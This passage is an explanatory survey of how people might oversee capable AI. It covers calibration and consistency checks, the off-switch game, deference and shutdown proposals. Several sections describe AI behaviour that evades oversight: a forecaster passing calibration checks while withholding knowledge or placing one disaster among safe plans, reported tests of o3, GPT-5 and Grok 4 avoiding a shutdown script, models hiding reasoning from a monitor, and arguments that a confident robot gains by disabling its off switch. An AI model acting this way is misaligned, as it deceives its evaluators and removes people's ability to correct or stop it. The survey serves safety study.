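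Even if the explanations keep up as AIs become more capable, the AIs will find more solutions that the trusted cases don't include. The evaluator will flag many of these, and people will have to judge plans they may not understand.

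## Calibration checks on a nearly certain forecaster

If people can't judge an AI's plans themselves, they can use a calibration check: they ask the AI how likely each plan is to go wrong, compare its answers with what happens, and grant or withdraw trust accordingly. They don't need to understand the AI's reasoning, but they do need enough forecasts and outcomes to compare.

### The Brier score

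In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

The score splits into three parts if we group the cases by forecast. Suppose that n of the N cases got the forecast p, that the event happened in a fraction q of those, and that it happened in a fraction b of all cases (the base rate). Summing over the groups,

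Brier score = Σ(n/N)(p − q)² − Σ(n/N)(q − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term, reliability, measures calibration error, so 0 is best. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it isn't. The last, base uncertainty, depends only on the events.

Suppose an AI forecasts whether each of 1,000 software changes will cause an outage, and 100 of them do:

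| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 10 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always certain and right | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Says 80 percent for the harmful changes, 5 percent for the rest | 0.006 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.006 |

The forecaster who always gives the base rate and the one who is always right both have perfect reliability. The third is the only miscalibrated one, yet it is far more useful than the first. Foster and Vohra (2011) make the same point in *Calibration* with a town where it rains every other day, and conclude that calibration can't distinguish good forecasters from excellent ones.

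Good calibration doesn't show that an AI is honest either. An AI that knew exactly which changes would cause outages could say 10 percent every time and pass. Its resolution would be zero, but the evaluator couldn't tell whether the AI lacked the knowledge or was withholding it.

### Too few errors to count

Suppose an AI assigns 99.9 percent confidence to each of its answers, and an evaluator wants to rule out that its true accuracy is only 99 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, the chance of n correct answers in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 299. The evaluator therefore needs about 300 cases without an error to reject the lower figure at the usual 5 percent level. This number grows about tenfold with each additional nine, so rejecting 99.9 percent in favour of 99.99 takes about 3,000 cases, and rejecting 99.99 in favour of 99.999 takes about 30,000.

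This test also fails some honest forecasters. An AI whose true accuracy is 99.9 percent has a 26 percent chance of making at least one error in 299 cases, and so failing. If the evaluator allows one error, the test needs 473 cases, and the honest AI still fails 8 percent of the time.

These figures assume that the cases are independent. If a hundred answers rest on the same belief about a database, they are closer to one case than to a hundred. Good test questions are also scarce. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament for AI systems in early 2026 with 297 scored questions, slightly too few for a bot to pass even if it was nearly certain of every answer and always right.

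The Brier score hardly registers overconfidence in a nearly certain forecaster. An AI that claims 99.9 percent confidence and is right 99 percent of the time makes ten times as many mistakes as its stated confidence implies, but its reliability term is only 0.00008. If it claimed 70 percent and was right 61 percent of the time, the term would be 0.008, a hundred times as large. The logarithmic score treats the two cases more equally, with average penalties for miscalibration of 0.014 and 0.018. But a shortage of cases is still a problem, because the penalty for overclaiming comes from the rare errors.

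A forecaster with perfect knowledge could also choose where to be wrong. It could say it is 99.9 percent sure that each of 1,000 plans is safe, knowing that 999 are safe and one will be a disaster, and its record would be perfectly calibrated. If an evaluator checked 300 of the plans at random, there would be a 70 percent chance of missing the bad one. Finding it wouldn't prove deception, because an honest AI would also make at least one error in 300 about a quarter of the time. The evaluator could check only the plans with the highest stakes, but there may be very few of those.

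### Passing without any knowledge

The forecaster who always says 10 percent has to know the base rate, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can pass a calibration check without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. But if the forecaster chooses partly at random, the opponent can't anticipate the next forecast, and the forecaster can get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration in the long run.

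Their 2011 review gives a short proof. Suppose the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, including the odds of any random choices but not their outcomes. It could calculate each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest 1/k, and be calibrated to within about 1/k. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, in a game like this, a player who randomises in the right way can guarantee as much without knowing the opponent's strategy as it could after learning it. So a single forecasting method works whatever Nature does.

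A stricter test would also check calibration on particular subsets of days. If the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet ones, a constant forecast of 50 percent is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Adding checks doesn't solve the problem, however. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) showed that a forecaster who knows the checks can pass every check a computer could carry out, although no computer could run the forecasting method required.

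Alvaro Sandroni extended the result beyond calibration. He showed that if a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can pass it just as reliably. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, which is itself a test of the same kind.

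Foster and Vohra's review describes several ways round this theorem, each of which changes what the evaluator needs:

- The evaluator can ask what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. Some tests of this kind catch every ignorant forecaster eventually, but it can take an extremely long time.
- The evaluator can compare several forecasters and check whether each stays calibrated on the days when the others gave a particular forecast. If one of them knows the true probabilities, an ignorant one can't pass. If none of them does, they can all pass a comparative test with false forecasts.
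- The evaluator can rely on the forecaster having limited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that reads the outcomes as a large number followed by its factors, and fails anyone who didn't expect the correct factors. To pass without knowledge, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which nobody is thought to be able to do efficiently.

The last of these weakens as AI improves, because a forecaster with enough computing power could pass without knowledge. The review suggests being sceptical when a forecaster passes a test far simpler than itself, and people testing a very capable AI would be in that position.

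An ignorant forecaster can stay calibrated against an unpredictable sequence, but it can't keep giving forecasts close to 0 or 100 percent and be right. High resolution on hard questions is therefore good evidence of knowledge, though not of honesty about the next question. The questions have to be hard because, as Alexander (2026) remarks in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive.

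### Forecasts that change what happens

So far, the forecasts haven't affected the outcomes. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real beliefs, but only if the report doesn't influence the event. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied reports that do influence the event.

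In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI says p, the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

An honest forecast is one that is still accurate after people have read it, which makes it a fixed point, where f(p) = p. Here there are three, at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The formula gives these expected Brier scores, where lower is better:

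| Forecast of a run | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 8.2 percent | 0.078 |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 0.090 |
| 60 percent | 60 percent | 0.240 |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 0.090 |
| 100 percent | 94.6 percent | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, and the announcement makes a run almost certain. Under the logarithmic score, which is based on surprise, its best forecast is also a high one, about 97 percent. A calibration check might eventually reveal that the forecast of 100 percent is 5 points too high. But a forecast of 90 percent would pass the check as easily as one of 10 percent, even though forecasting 90 percent helps to ruin the bank. If the highest fixed point were 95 percent instead of 90, even an AI that gave only honest forecasts would score better by predicting the run.

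The distortion can occur without panics and with only one fixed point. Suppose the only honest forecast is 30 percent, and moving the forecast by ten points moves the true probability by two in the same direction. The forecaster then gets the best Brier score by saying 23 percent, which lowers the true probability to about 29. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it is at an extreme. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, which they consider substantial.

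A forecaster that can't foresee how people will react to its forecasts can't use those reactions to improve its score. As it learns to predict them, it can score better by making the world easier to predict. This is an inversion, because the more dangerous forecast gets the better score. It requires a forecaster that not only foresees reactions but also chooses its forecasts for their effect on the score. The shortage of errors near certainty is only a degradation, because a calibration check with too few cases stops separating good forecasters from bad ones but doesn't favour the bad ones.

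Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes, but the penalty for a given error then varies enormously with the probability. An AI trained on such a rule might forecast much less accurately near 50 percent than near 67. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Even with two outcomes, the scoring would still favor one of the most extreme fixed points.

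A better repair is to train the AI to match the outcomes that its last forecast led to, without rewarding it for influencing them. In the bank example, repeatedly replacing the forecast p with f(p) leads to 10 percent from any starting point below 60 percent, and to 90 percent from any above it. The final forecast is honest, and the AI hasn't chosen it to improve its score, but what happens to the bank now depends on where training started. Other researchers have proposed asking only about cases where nobody reads the forecast.

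*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers people who choose among several actions after asking what would happen under each. It proposes making two or more predictors compete in a zero-sum game. If each predictor's reward is its own score minus its rival's, making the world easier to predict raises both scores equally and leaves their rewards unchanged.

### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on typical forecasting tournament questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The latest difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though the top four individual forecasters were all human.

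On the 99 questions shared in the spring comparison, the professionals did better 64 percent of the time, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The 95 percent confidence interval for the bots' score relative to the professionals ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so it would take many more questions to tell which team was better.

Other rankings show similar results. ForecastBench compares AI with elite human forecasters, and its team announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot leading Metaculus's summer cup in August, with bots in five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

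In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander describes where this success may not carry over. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind the top human forecasters on such questions. A person deciding whether to approve an AI's plan needs conditional forecasts of this kind. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. One such miss is weak evidence, but Alexander points to a long list of similar ones.

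### How well language models state their confidence

Many safety proposals would use a language model's stated confidence in its answer, for example to decide when it should ask a person for help. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models' next-word probabilities are well calibrated after initial training, but that later training to follow instructions and please human raters makes the models' calibration much worse. One cause is that the reward models that stand in for human raters in this training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

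Confident errors seem to come from specific parts of the model. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models on three datasets and traced inflated confidence to a small set of components in the middle and later layers. Adjusting those components while the models ran substantially improved calibration.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of whether its answer is right, but this estimate is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states. The two signals correspond to directions in the model's internal activity that are nearly at right angles. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal estimate greatly reduced the calibration error. This is evidence that a model can have better information about its own accuracy than it reports,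 even when nobody has trained it to mislead.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's stated confidence if it rewards confident correct answers and penalises confident wrong ones, as in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026). After this training, the rate of wrong answers with stated confidence above 50 percent fell more than tenfold, and most of the remaining errors came with low confidence. The model also became more cautious about its correct answers, so some of the drop may reflect lower confidence in general. Lowering the confidence of a wrong answer from 60 percent to 40 would reduce the measured rate, but that is very different from fixing an error stated with 99.9 percent confidence.

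*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models keep giving a narrow range of confidence values throughout reinforcement learning, even when the reward penalises miscalibration. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always says 90 percent has perfect reliability but no resolution, like the forecaster that always gives the base rate. Using ordinary fine-tuning beforehand to change the models' initial confidence values improved the results of all five reinforcement learning methods tested, without making the answers less accurate.

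### Consistency checks

Calibration checks require known outcomes, which for long-term forecasts may be decades away. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose looking for contradictions between forecasts instead. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of those forecasts is wrong, and anyone can see this without being a better forecaster than the model.

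Consistency checks can find errors even in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so Leela's evaluation should stay the same. In a test of 200,000 such positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 in 20 percent of them, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the check. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more than random sampling did.

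*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores the inconsistency of an AI's forecasts by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For example, if an AI gives each of two rival parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, a trader who bets against both is sure to make money. The paper used ten kinds of check, and better consistency scores went with better Brier scores in all the forecasters it tested. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, while others gave little information.

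A forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything shows why the checks differ so much. It passes seven of the ten, including the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. It fails when it has to multiply probabilities. The chance of two events both happening should equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the forecaster answers 0.5. This kind of check was among those most closely related to accuracy.

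Unlike the Brier score, the profit measure stays fairly sensitive near certainty. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 99.9 percent and its opposite 1 percent, so the total is 0.9 points too high. The guaranteed profit is nearly 60 times as large as for the same discrepancy around 50 percent, but it is still only 0.005. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed only at 0.01 or more, so this forecaster would pass, even though its two answers differ tenfold on the chance that the event won't happen. An evaluator of very confident forecasters would need a stricter threshold and would have to tolerate more false alarms from random variation between answers.

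Consistency is also a poor training target. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers until related forecasts agreed. It improved on the checks used for the adjustment but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. The models they tested were from 2024, and de Neufville notes that current forecasting agents understand that probabilities add up to 100 percent. The simplest checks may therefore already be less useful for identifying the better forecaster.

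A forecaster that answered every question from the same false picture of the world would pass every consistency check, as would one that was always right. Fluri and colleagues hope consistency checks could still help catch lies, because they assume it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. To stay consistent, an AI that calls a dangerous plan safe would also have to give false answers about the plan's side effects, its costs and what other people will say about it, even if the evaluator asks each question in a separate session. More questions make the lie harder to maintain. But a better forecaster can also work out more of what the lie implies, so the check depends on the evaluator thinking of a connection the AI has missed.

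## Deferring to people because of uncertainty

Calibration checks help people decide whether to trust an AI, while deference schemes aim to make the AI want people to decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) start from the familiar worry that almost any goal gives a robot a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. They suggest building a robot that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. If the person reaches for the off switch, the robot can treat this as evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

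### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot is considering one action, such as selling its owner's old car. The action is worth U to the owner, who knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the owner, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The owner then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

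A rational owner allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. Averaged over the robot's belief, that is E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from waiting is therefore

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

When the robot expects the action to be good, E[U] is positive, and the gain from deferring is the average of max(U, 0) − U. This difference is zero when the action is good and −U when it is bad, so the gain is E[max(−U, 0)], the average harm that the veto prevents, which can't be negative.

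If the robot's belief is a bell curve with a positive centre m and width σ, this works out as

gain = σφ(m/σ) − mΦ(−m/σ),

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability below z, as before. Here σ measures the robot's doubt about what the owner wants. With m = 1:

| σ | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 percent | 0.40 |
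| 1 | 16 percent | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 percent | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003 percent | 0.000002 |

The gain from waiting shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. A completely certain robot is indifferent between waiting and acting, so even a slight drawback to waiting is enough to make it act. If asking uses 0.01 of the owner's time, the robot stops asking once its uncertainty, σ, falls below about 0.58.

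Human error has a stronger effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If the owner makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time, the gain is 0.31 when σ is 2 and 0.02 when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, the gain is −0.05, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in a milder model, where people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any kind of human error and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

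Designers could try to keep the robot unsure by programming it to underrate the evidence about its owner's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of what the owner wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

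### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn how much its action is worth to the owner only from the owner's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky objects that a capable AI will nearly always have another source, an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference.

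Suppose an AI has three equally likely theories of what people value. Pursuing the right theory is worth 10 and pursuing a wrong one is worth 0, so acting on a guess is worth about 3.3 on average. If the AI lets people switch it off, they will pursue their values themselves, less efficiently, which is worth 6. Shutting down is therefore better than guessing. But the AI could also stay on, study people until it knew which theory was right, and then act on it. If the delay reduces the value by 1, this plan is worth 9. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still unsure.

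Making the AI's uncertainty harder to resolve doesn't help. If the AI thought human behaviour revealed nothing about the right theory, it would have no reason to expect people to do better than it could. If no possible observation could settle the question, the AI would maximise the average over its theories, which amounts to having one fixed goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that is supposed to satisfy human preferences. The AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and because it is unsure which colour that is, it has a reason to pay attention to people. But if it is unsure only about the colour, no protest will convince it that people don't want paperclips.

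Defenders of the approach reply that the AI with three theories is right to resist. If one of its theories is true, the AI achieves 9 by people's own standards if it stays on, and they would lose 3 by switching it off. The defenders argue that people don't need a veto over a robot that is certain and right. They say the paperclip AI goes wrong because the truth isn't among its theories, and that nobody claimed the scheme would work in that case.

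This answers the objection logically, but designers still have the very hard job of giving the AI a set of theories about what people value that includes the correct one, and a way of learning which one that is. Many people want an off switch because they expect mistakes in that work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that knew exactly what its owner wanted might still not know some fact about the world that the owner knows.

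### Confident and wrong

The robot in the off-switch game shows how much depends on whether its confidence is justified. Suppose again that its belief is centred on 1 and that the owner errs 5 percent of the time. The action might really be worth 1, as the robot expects, or it might be worth −1:

| σ | The robot's choice | Average result if the action is worth 1 | Average result if it is worth −1 |
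|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Waits | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | Acts | 1 | −1 |

Compared with waiting, acting alone leaves the more confident robot 0.05 better off if its belief is right and 0.95 worse off if it is wrong. If these are the only two possibilities, acting alone is better on average only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 5 percent of cases, so it must be more reliable than its owner. With σ at 0.5, the robot puts the chance of harm at 2.3 percent, so by its own estimate it meets that standard. If it is actually wrong one time in five, acting yields 0.6 on average, while waiting yields 0.75.

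Certainty is dangerous when it exceeds accuracy. Calibration checks are meant to detect this, but they need very many cases to test a forecaster who is nearly certain.

An AI can also be unsure and still ignore people, if it is unsure about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth 2 or −50, depending on an unknown fact about the person's preferences, and a safe action is always worth 1. One robot in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever it learns about the person, even when told to stop.

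The unknown fact makes the risky action disastrous half the time, so 5 percent of all robots lose 50, an average loss of 2.5 per robot. The others can earn at most 2 each, so the person should not switch any robot on. Adding an off switch that the robot is free to ignore doesn't change this result. If the robot is hard-wired to obey the switch, the average result rises to 0.9, but only as long as a faulty robot can't bypass the switch.

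Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a robot that works correctly switches itself off. If the reward equals what the robot would have gained by continuing, it will still avoid the switch whenever doing so brings even a slight benefit. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong, rather than on the whole system being free of errors.

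*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how a robot's obedience changes as it learns its owner's preferences from a series of orders. If the owner sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model can do better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. In the paper's simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the owner.

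That is good news if the robot's model is right. When the model left out features that the owner cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

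They also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it thinks of them. For each one, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order were its only evidence about the owner. A robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain an order should nearly always follow that order. If it would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

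Carey describes a robot that would pass a test of how well it predicts a person's choices and still be dangerous. The robot can't tell two actions apart, and it always performs the worse one when it means to do either. To the robot, the person seems to choose the same action every time, so it predicts the choices perfectly. If the better action is shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders forever while predicting every one correctly.

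### People who see less than the AI

The original game assumes that the owner knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

In their example, an AI has a program that will delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the program is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

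| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the user should say no to version 1.0 and yes to version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is safe enough that the AI gains by not giving an ill-informed user the chance to block it.

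Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always wait without losing anything if the person sees everything the AI sees, and that it never needs to wait if it sees everything the person sees. In the file example, the average rises to 2 if either of them knows both facts, but the user has a reason to keep the veto only if the user is the one who knows them. An AI that came to know everything the user knows would have no reason to ask, even though it wants exactly what the user wants.

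Between these extremes, deference doesn't change steadily with knowledge. Garber and colleagues found cases where an AI deferred less when the person had more information, and others where it deferred less when it had less information itself. Letting the AI and the person exchange short messages could also reduce deference. But if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to them.

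### Shutdown without uncertainty

Thorstad (2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*) is more optimistic about deference, at least when the stakes are very high. An urgent human request to stop is strong evidence that continuing would be catastrophic, and an AI that cares at all about human preferences should take it seriously.

How seriously the AI should take such a request depends on how much doubt it had beforehand. Suppose the request is 20 times as likely if the AI's plan is catastrophic as if it isn't. An AI that already gave catastrophe a 10 percent chance should raise that to 69 percent, but one that gave it a chance of one in a million should raise it only to about one in 50,000. Thorstad's argument therefore still works only if the AI is unsure or values respecting people's wishes for its own sake. Thorstad replies that anyone who assumes AIs will care little about human preferences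 has to defend that assumption.

Thorstad also reviews tests of real language models, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned models that continuing a series of maths problems would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the 13 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. These models are from 2025 and no real harm was at stake, so the tests are better evidence about unclear instructions than about an AI that is sure it knows best.

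Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to make an AI accept shutdown however certain it is. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer a thousand paperclips to ten if it will be shut down on Friday either way. But it would choose at random between ten paperclips with a shutdown on Friday and a thousand with a shutdown on Sunday.

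Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, this agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. It therefore won't give up anything to delay the shutdown, even if its goals are badly wrong. The scheme doesn't require the agent to be ignorant of anything, so better forecasts shouldn't weaken it.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents in this way by lowering their reward when they kept choosing futures of the same length. They then tested language models in an unfamiliar setting, where the models could pay to influence when they were shut down. The average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on at most 1 percent afterwards. A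 probability of 0.23 or 0.30 would still be far too high for a dangerous AI.

Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much. In a simple game where an agent could collect far more coins by staying on longer, it would still choose the shorter game about half the time, and there is no upper limit on how many coins it could lose this way. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that the agent may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Armstrong and Levinstein's Alice similarly plans for the remote possibility that Bob is off.

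Hudson's own proposal changes what the agent is rewarded for. Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, or first take a detour to press a button that blocks shutdown requests. Going straight is worth 10 if the robot refuses a shutdown request and 5 if it accepts, and the detour is worth 9. Hudson would reward the robot at each step with the value it predicts it would get by refusing, even if it accepts, plus a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting is worth 10.1, more than any other option.

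Better forecasts would change the estimates of 10 and 9 but not the bonus, so this scheme doesn't depend on ignorance either. But it requires that blocking a request always leaves the robot worse off. Hudson tested the scheme in simple grid worlds and gave language models a version of it as a written instruction. The instruction greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to get past a monitor that could shut them down.

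Another approach is to rank obedience above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent separate scores for safety and performance, and safety takes priority whenever they conflict. The paper proves that such an agent accepts correction in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, where an agent that cared only about the shared payoff might not. Over many rounds, with imperfectly learned scores, it proves only an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

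*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still argues that a safe AI needs to be unsure of human preferences, and adds that it needs to leave some options unranked. It treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task, so the prospect of doing the task well can't outweigh it.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can also ask for help while learning. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many possible models of the world and has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose actions for it.

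The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches, say, 95 percent. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It asks the mentor if this estimate beats its own plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero.

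Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Early on, the agent might expect 0.7 from the mentor and, in the worst case, 0.3 from its own plan. The gap is 0.4, so it asks the mentor 20 percent of the time. Once the worst-case value of its own plan rises to 0.68, it asks 1 percent of the time. When that value reaches 0.7, it stops asking.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent asking its mentor eventually falls to zero. As evidence accumulates, the models the agent still considers plausible come to predict the results of its own plan accurately. Its worst-case estimate is then barely worse than the actual outcome. If the mentor still seemed to do better, the agent would keep asking and learning from the answers until it either did as well as the mentor or found that the mentor had no advantage.

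The agent therefore eventually stops asking the mentor for help, for the same reason as in the off-switch game, but it has another safeguard. For events that aren't too complex to describe, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with high probability, it never causes one that hasn't happened before, leaving any first occurrence to the mentor. This guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, including after it stops asking, and designers don't have to list the dangerous events in advance.

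Both results assume that the true model is among those the agent considers. If it isn't, the remaining models could agree and all be wrong, and the agent would stop asking just as it would if they were right. Cohen and Hutter can meet the assumption in theory by including every model that a computer could approximate, but no real computer could do the calculation.

### A guardrail that improves with evidence

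An AI that asks people for guidance because it is uncertain will defer to them less as it becomes more certain. Uncertainty can instead be a reason to block an action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action and rejects those above a threshold.

They introduce it with a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the member with the right theory foresees. If the committee instead uses the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk.

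In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts. It picks the theory with the largest product, then uses that theory's chance of harm as its estimate. Here is an example with three theories about one action:

| Theory | Chance of harm | Probability at first | Product | Probability later | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
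| A | 1 percent | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.979 | 0.0098 |
| B | 20 percent | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| C | 90 percent | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

At first the guardrail picks theory C, although A is the most likely theory, so it estimates the risk at 90 percent and blocks the action. After more evidence for A, it picks A, estimates the risk at 1 percent and allows the action. If the evidence had favoured C, the estimate would have stayed at 90 percent. With better knowledge, the guardrail can thus tell harmless actions from dangerous ones, so this is the one of the five possible results in which the criterion improves.

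Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the estimate is never below the true chance of harm. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. Suppose C is true but, by bad luck, the early evidence has favoured A and produced the later probabilities in the table. The guardrail would then estimate the risk at 1 percent when it is really 90 percent.

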